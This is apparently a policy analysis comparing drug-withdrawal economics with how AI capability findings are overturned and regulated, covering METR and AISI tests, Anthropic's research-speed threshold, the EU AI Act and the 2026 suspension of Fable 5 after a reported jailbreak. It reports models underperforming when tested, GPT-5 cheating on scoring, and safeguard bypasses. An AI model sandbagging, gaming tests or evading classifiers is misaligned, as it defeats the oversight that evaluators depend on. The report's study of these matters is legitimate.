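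The legal costs came later. Merck (2007) announced that it would pay $4.85 billion, without admitting fault, to settle claims over heart attacks and strokes. It had also set aside about $1.9 billion for its legal defense since 2004. In 2011 it agreed to pay the federal government and the states another $950 million in a criminal fine and a civil settlement (Justice Department, *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*). Merck pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil settlement covered the same promotion and allegations that Merck had made misleading statements about the drug's heart risk to increase sales.

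| | Amount | Equivalent in 2003 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for legal defense, 2004–2007 | $1.9 billion | 9 months |
| Settlement with patients, 2007 | $4.85 billion | 23 months |
| Criminal fine, 2011 | $0.32 billion | 1.5 months |
| Civil settlement with governments, 2011 | $0.63 billion | 3 months |
| Total | $7.7 billion | 37 months |

Merck sold rofecoxib for about 29 months after the label change of April 2002, when the case for such wide use had become weak. At the 2003 rate, those sales were worth about $6 billion. Production costs were about a fifth of Merck's total revenue that year. At that ratio, the rofecoxib sales would have left nearly $5 billion before marketing and other expenses. Merck's legal bill was larger than that, but much of it related to earlier conduct. The drug had been on sale for almost three years before the label change, and the illegal arthritis promotion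 ended when the FDA approved that use. If half of the patient settlement and defense costs resulted from the later sales, that half was about $3.4 billion, and those sales could still have been profitable.

This calculation is rough and omits an $830 million settlement with shareholders in 2016, and nobody has shown that Merck reasoned this way. But if one of the largest settlements in the drug industry's history leaves the answer in doubt, smaller ones probably deter very little. Merck also paid the federal penalties seven years after it stopped selling the drug. After that long, many of the managers responsible for a decision may have left the company.

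Damages are low partly because patients struggle to prove what caused their injuries. To qualify for the Vioxx settlement, they needed medical proof of a heart attack or stroke, records showing that they had received at least 30 pills, and evidence that they had probably taken some in the previous two weeks. Merck had won 12 of the 17 jury verdicts it listed, and a lawyer for the plaintiffs called causation in individual cases "a very difficult issue". If Graham's estimate of 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks is right, the $4.85 billion settlement comes to only $35,000 to $55,000 each. Lawsuits are therefore a weak deterrent when a drug raises the rate of an already common injury, and regulators are also slow to detect that kind of harm. A drug like Makena, which doesn't seem to work but harms few people, leads to even fewer injury claims.

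The risk of lawsuits matters more to a sponsor once the evidence is clear. When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label. He was probably right, since the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 the following February that the drug's balance of benefits and risks supported marketing it. But after the APPROVe trial, Merck could no longer explain the heart attacks as a result of comparing the drug with naproxen, and anyone injured later would have had a stronger case. Gilmartin's stated reasons for the withdrawal were that patients had alternatives and that the data raised questions.

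### Reputation, insurers and doctors

Most large sponsors will need the FDA's approval again. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives even a profitable company a strong incentive to behave well, because new drugs earn more than old ones, partly thanks to patents. A good reputation with the agency can improve a drug's chance of approval and shorten the wait. A sponsor might have five drugs in development, each of which would earn $1 billion a year. A bitter dispute that created a 10 percent chance of a six-month delay for each drug would cost the sponsor $250 million in expected earnings.

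By this argument, Amgen should have given up avacopan quickly. BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos* reports that the drug brought in about 1.2 percent of the company's revenue in 2025, so Amgen has far more at stake in its other products. It contested the withdrawal anyway. Analysts had expected annual sales to rise from $459 million to $1.2 billion by 2031, so the drug's current revenue understates its value. Amgen may also believe that avacopan works, or that the FDA won't hold a well-argued defense against the company. A small company with one promising drug has even less reason to worry about its reputation, since it may not survive to submit another. ChemoCentryx was close to that position when its staff searched the avacopan data for patients to reclassify.

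Insurers can reduce a sponsor's gains from delay by refusing to pay. Aducanumab, which had accelerated approval, failed to gain Medicare coverage amid doubts about its effectiveness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Delays in FDA's accelerated approval drugs cost US $18B*. Medicare would pay for it only in clinical trials. Its sponsor, Biogen, abandoned both the drug and its confirmatory trial in 2024, so the refusal may have kept researchers from learning whether the drug works, as well as depriving Biogen of sales. Such refusals are unusual. AJMC (2025) notes that insurers, especially Medicare, pay full price for drugs that may later prove less effective than hoped.

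Doctors can also start prescribing a drug less before the FDA acts, as happened in the cancer study that Craven reported on. The study covered four uses of three drugs, and the time from a failed trial to formal withdrawal ranged from one to 47 months. The investigators couldn't tell whether doctors had changed their minds or insurers had stopped paying. In either case, a sponsor that fights withdrawal for years may be defending shrinking sales. Sales probably fall less when patients have no good alternative, which Makena's sponsor said was true of its patients.

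### Why the FDA hesitates

FDA officials have their own reasons to put off a withdrawal. Withdrawing a drug can look like an admission that approving it was a mistake, and Graham complained to the Senate in 2004 that the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. The admission is especially awkward if the agency's leaders overruled their own experts. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and identified three that the FDA had granted despite its reviewers' or advisers' concerns. For two of the three, the agency had considered analyses outside the sponsor's original plan. Two of the drugs have since left the market. Avacopan is a less awkward case because officials can say that the sponsor misled them.

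Patients who want to keep a drug also put pressure on the agency. They know what they stand to lose, while people who avoid a heart attack because the FDA withdrew a drug never find out. Gaffney describes a sustained public campaign that opposed the withdrawal of Makena and stressed how heavily premature birth affects Black women. Amgen (2026) cites feedback from patients and doctors about keeping access to avacopan, one of few treatments for severe disease. These concerns can be sincere and reasonable even though they help the sponsor.

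The FDA's workload favors delay too. The agency has target dates for reviewing new drugs, but no deadline for deciding a contested withdrawal. When staff are short, as they were during the pandemic, an official who postpones a withdrawal misses no target. The pressure reverses when deaths become public. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, senators asked the FDA why it hadn't acted sooner.

### When delay buys better evidence

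Waiting can be worthwhile if a study that could change the decision will finish soon. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access to cancer drugs cost Medicare about $263,000 per year of life gained. With early access capped at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the estimate fell to about $179,000. Early access therefore seems to be better value when the trial finishes promptly than when it runs late.

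Amgen's dispute with the FDA produced some useful evidence through Duke's review of the avacopan trial. MedCity News (2026) reported that the company disclosed the review in a letter dated June 1, the last day it could request a hearing. Amgen had the results by late July. But the reviewers worked from existing records, so they didn't need new patients to start the drug. The required safety study does need new patients, and at its pace so far, enrolling them would take about 60 more years. Keeping avacopan on sale therefore isn't producing that evidence at a useful speed.

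A large company can often pay for a study even after losing a drug's approval, as Roche did with bevacizumab, but a small company may depend on the drug's sales, as the sponsor of elamipretide did. Patients join a study more readily when they can't get the drug elsewhere.

A regulator can also make delay less profitable while still leaving time for evidence. One way is to close the drug to new patients, as Britain did with avacopan. If this halved the hypothetical drug's sales during a 24-month dispute, and profit and expected damages fell in proportion, the sponsor would gain $100 million from contesting the withdrawal instead of $340 million.

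## How a below-threshold AI finding is overturned and what the rules then allow

New evidence about a drug usually takes years to gather, because investigators have to wait for patients to recover, get sick or die. An AI model can fail a test one month and pass it the next, with no change to the model, if a second tester finds a better way of using it.

### Why a failed test proves little

Later testers may use better methods to draw out a model's abilities, including further training on the task if they have its weights (the numbers that training produces). A model may also underperform when tested. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used another AI to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this, as its *Progress Report* (2025) describes.

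Repeating a test can also change its result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.5 percent of independent attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.995^n, or about 61 percent for 100 attempts, so most testers who stopped there would record no successes. By the rule of three, 100 failures only exclude success rates above roughly 3 percent. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 99 percent. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 1,000 attempts at that price would cost $10,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

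The attempts in a real test are often not independent, which makes a negative result weaker still. If only one prompt in 20 works, and it works 10 percent of the time, the average success rate is again 0.5 percent. A tester who tries 100 different prompts once each will see no success about 61 percent of the time, as before, but one who picks a single prompt and runs it 100 times will see none about 95 percent of the time. Running it 1,000 times would hardly help, because the prompt is probably one that never works. The number of attempts therefore means little unless the testers also varied their approach.

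Whether a 0.5 percent success rate is dangerous depends on how easily the user can recognize a success. A criminal trying to break into a network knows at once which attempt worked and can ignore the other 199, although the failures may alert the defenders. Someone who asks for instructions to make a pathogen can't pick out the one good answer in 200 without extensive laboratory work. A capability threshold should therefore specify both a success rate and the number of attempts a user could realistically make.

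On long tasks, a modest improvement in tools can take a model from almost always failing to often succeeding, even if the model becomes only a little better at each step. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, has 32 steps. If a model completed each step 90 percent of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish the attack about 3 percent of the time. A tool that prevented half of its mistakes would raise that to 19 percent, and one that prevented four fifths of them would raise it to 52 percent. Real models recover from some mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

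A positive result can also be wrong. The answer may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR's monitoring of GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating, so testers need to check that a success is genuine before they overturn an earlier finding.

### Estimates that changed after better testing

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to roughly three and a half hours in January 2026. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The January estimate used 228 tasks instead of 170, including about twice as many that take a person eight hours or more. METR had also switched the software that runs the tests, so the longer tasks may not explain the whole difference.

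The new estimate was well within the original confidence interval of about 1 to 4.5 hours, so it would not have surprised a regulator who had read the interval. But under a rule based only on the central estimate, with a threshold of three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in August and above it in January. The same revision lowered the estimates for some older models, so better tests don't always make a model look more capable.

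Newer models are too capable for these tests. The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Anthropic's Claude Mythos because only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. When a model completes nearly every task, the tester can establish only a minimum for its ability. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the same difficulty and added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

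AISI's estimates changed when it gave models more computing time. In early 2026 it reported tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and on a shorter attack against an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. The higher limit required money but no special skill. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones. The best single run in the study completed 22.

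None of those seven models finished the attack. The Decoder reported that AISI later found Claude Mythos Preview could complete such an attack, though the institute expected this to threaten only weakly defended networks at first. Mythos was a new model, so its success didn't overturn any finding about an older one. Regulators need to distinguish a stronger model, which calls for a new assessment, from a better test of an old model, which means that the existing assessment was wrong or has become outdated.

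Some negative findings survive determined attempts to overturn them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It let the biology version browse the web and trained the hacking version on security puzzles. Even then, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model alone, because OpenAI tried what an attacker would try. A later team with better training data might still make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

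### Anthropic and the speed of its own research

The best documented revision so far concerns the pace of a company's research, not whether a model can carry out an attack. If AI models greatly speed up the development of their successors, a company may have new dangerous capabilities before it has learned to test for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for this risk. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

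Anthropic sets its own threshold for automated AI research and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but a drug sponsor can't revise the definition of substantial evidence between two applications.

In its previous report, from February, Anthropic had concluded that the risk from automated research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR based its criticism on the report's argument, not on new tests showing that the model was more capable.

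*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic also raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It made that correction because it had overestimated its safeguards, and elicitation played no part.

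The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

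METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number. The difference mattered because the threshold turned it into a yes-or-no answer, and the public version gave that answer with more confidence than the private version supported.

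METR published its own assessment of the speed-up on the same day. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic had given METR's team benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it audited records, as the FDA does when it reviews a drug application, rather than running new tests.

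The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's rate of increase after October 2025 with its earlier rate since March 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documents for two recent models put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more and then at about 1.7, and that the estimate rose to about 1.9 when METR included more internal models. The data from public models alone could equally well show one sudden jump when Mythos appeared, but adding the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more likely.

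| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Capability index, other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Capability index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | about 2 |

The confidence interval in the main analysis reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about benchmark difficulty. Brinsa reports that METR considered most of the alternative analyses about as good a fit to the data. The team said that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than METR's finding about well-specified tasks, where a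 computer or a person can easily grade the answer. Progress on open-ended work may be slower.

METR also had to decide how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress was twice as fast as before, AI's share would correspond to a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Whether Anthropic had crossed a twofold threshold therefore depends partly on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part AI caused.

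Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about data they can't see, more than METR itself thought was ideal.

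On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In an earlier version of the filing, it had said only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Zinner points out that in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the documentation concerns a particular model. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

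A threshold that counts expected progress lets the company prepare before the danger arrives. It is also harder to test, because another team can repeat a test of what a model does today but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's determination was about its research as a whole, so it did not put any one model in a stricter class.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

A company's threshold binds only the company, but the European Union's AI Act provides a legal route for reclassifying a model. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has a stricter class for those with "systemic risk". Developers of models in that class must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, in addition to following the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models.

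Under Article 51, a model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

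The presumption is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing its training will use, but later tests can't change that number. Most of the leading models are above 10^25 operations and so are already in the stricter class, which is the Act's highest. If testers discovered that one of these models could attack a power grid, its classification would stay the same, though its developer would have to reassess the risk. Reclassification matters mainly for smaller models that are unexpectedly capable, for instance because their developer trained them on a stronger model's answers.

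The definition of high-impact capabilities creates another difficulty because it compares each model with the best ones available. Suppose new tests show that a model from 2024 can break into a hospital's computers. The model may still fall outside the definition because it is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, even though their release made it no less dangerous to the hospital. The Commission could designate the old model under its broader criteria, but the developer would have a reasonable argument against the designation.

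The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model has high-impact capabilities, or of when it becomes known that the model will have them. Like Anthropic's threshold, this duty can apply before the model has those capabilities. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If it doesn't prove this, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the stricter class.

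If it receives no notification, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its size and its number of users. Two equally capable models could therefore be classified differently if one has far more users. That is sensible if the aim is to limit total harm, though it departs from a pure capability threshold.

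Evidence from outside the company can reach the Commission through a panel of independent scientific experts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter class. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts, and may include information it has gathered itself. It doesn't have to prove its suspicion, so an alert suits a case where outside testers have found one worrying result but lack the access to investigate further. The alert permits the Commission to act but doesn't require it to.

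The Commission can then test the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can demand access through the model's API or by other means, including access to the source code. The Commission can therefore repeat earlier tests with better elicitation, whereas the FDA normally reviews a sponsor's trials without running its own.

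*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its ordinary duties, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can make such requests where "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a developer that ignores one. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A recall would work reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it couldn't retrieve copies of weights that people have already downloaded.

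Article 94, which borrows from the EU's general product rules, normally gives the developer at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, or less if the matter is urgent. The Commission does not have to hold a trial-like hearing like the one Amgen has demanded for avacopan, though the developer can challenge the decision in court afterwards. So the Commission could, in principle, restrict a model within weeks of finishing its evaluation.

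A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for reassessment, but only after six months and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The wait could be frustrating if the original finding came from a faulty test, since the error might be obvious within days. But a designation adds duties without removing the model from sale, so a mistaken one would do much less harm in six months than a mistaken withdrawal.

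The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far above the $10 million limit on FDA fines for neglecting a required safety study. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if these fail. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, although their models' original tests are the most out of date.

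The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, deals with outdated tests more directly. Signatories promise to revise their safety reports when something materially undermines their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget and advances in testing methods. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. If developers keep these promises, most revised findings will reach the AI Office without an alert or an investigation. The weakness is that the developer decides, at least at first, whether its old reasoning still holds.

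### The classified benchmark in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also creates a category based on capability, but attaches few duties to it. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the order directs national security agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process that determines which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order focuses mainly on cybersecurity.

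A developer may ask the government to check whether a model it is building falls into the category. If it does, the developer is invited to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, with protections for its trade secrets. The government may share this access with "trusted partners" to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order gives the government no veto, and the developer still chooses the release date.

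Publishing the tasks in a hacking benchmark could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But if the tasks are secret, outside researchers can't tell whether the testers used good tools or allowed enough tokens, and a company that disagrees with the result may not be able to see why its model was classified. A drug sponsor facing withdrawal at least receives the FDA's reasons in a public notice. The administration hasn't published the framework that was supposed to supply the details, and The Information reported in early November that it was refusing to release information about the framework.

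The order also focuses on the weeks before release. Suppose a model falls below the benchmark in July, goes on sale, and exceeds it in December because someone has built better hacking tools for it. Thirty days of early access before release would no longer help. The government could ask the developer to limit access or add safeguards, but the order gives it no power to require either. WilmerHale expects that parts of the framework may appear in government contracts and cybersecurity guidance, which could eventually make "covered" status matter more after a model's release.

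As of early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor the US government had announced moving a released model into a stricter class because later tests found it more capable than earlier ones had. The Commission would find it hard to reclassify a model quietly, because Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. The US government could have changed a model's status under its classified benchmark without telling the public. Its strongest known action against a released model, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June, relied on export controls instead.

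## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to stop offering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. This is the closest AI has come to a drug withdrawal, but the dispute was about whether the safeguards on one of the models worked. Nobody had discovered that the models were more capable than Anthropic had said.

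### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on June 9, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers to redirect dangerous requests to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had told the government about the release in advance and says officials explicitly approved it, as Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026).

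Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' leading models worried him too. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

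Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a license before Anthropic could give access to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees and others in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone.

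### The "is-informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods, software and technology American companies need a license to export. It usually does this through published rules and lists, but it can also inform one company by private letter that a particular product now needs a license. BIS has often used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

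Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation that requires BIS to find an unacceptable risk that the product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The first ground fits the order badly, because Lutnick restricted access for citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the risk finding, but calls applying the regulation to the whole world unprecedented.

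BIS doesn't have to publish the letter, invite comments or hold a hearing before the requirement takes effect. Congress has also exempted actions under the 2018 Act from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review, so a challenger generally has to argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. Lutnick's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. In it, he explained how to apply for a license and warned of criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reasons for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

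Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies. The twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also covered the evidence for the risk finding and the criteria for lifting the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the department's letter imposing the order had not needed an interagency review.

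It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

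The government's best reply is probably that access does give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

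Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop them, a point the two sides disputed.

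Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the first round of talks ended without a deal. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 access for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number of approved companies and federal agencies at more than 100, all American. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

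Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government could limit the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing who used it. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on its safeguards, which Anthropic was still repairing.

The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

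Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could learn the technique. The government and Anthropic could have used such a scale on June 12, when they had no agreed way to decide whether the weakness was serious.

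### How serious the evidence was

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, publicly defended the order in detail. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to pull the model. Other officials complained that the company had dismissed their concerns. Officials could also reasonably argue that a gap in the safeguards mattered more than it would in a weaker model, because Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards.

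Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that these grounds did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute.

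Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Independent specialists largely agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon findings at Anthropic's request and denied that they showed a jailbreak. In her view, the researchers had asked for help that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). More than 100 security leaders and experts then signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the order (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block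 Fable access*). They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous. Many of the signatories had probably not read the research, because the letter gives their "understanding" of it.

The specialists seem to have been right about what Amazon's researchers obtained. But a jailbreak test, like a capability test, gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Another team might have used the same weakness to get something that weaker models can't provide. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. That is reassuring, but officials could not have known it on June 12. They could easily have defended a pause of a few days to find out, but an order that gave no reasons and applied "until further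 notice" is harder to defend.

Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center later tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the original safeguards, the case for an emergency looks weaker.

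### Suspicions of a political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government had singled the company out. The Cato Institute argued that if hacking ability justified the restriction, the government should have restricted other companies' models too.

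An administration official answered the second point by telling Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Another official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order. Some evidence supports this. On June 26 OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request. But a request before release is much milder than an order to shut down a product already in use.

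Some of the government's worries also predated the jailbreak. Officials had approved 111 organizations to receive the earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when asked, but the administration had already threatened export controls, and the National Security Agency was pressing for them before Fable 5 came out. The security concerns were therefore probably real, and bad relations may have made officials less willing to wait for better evidence.

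### Emergency action more than reclassification

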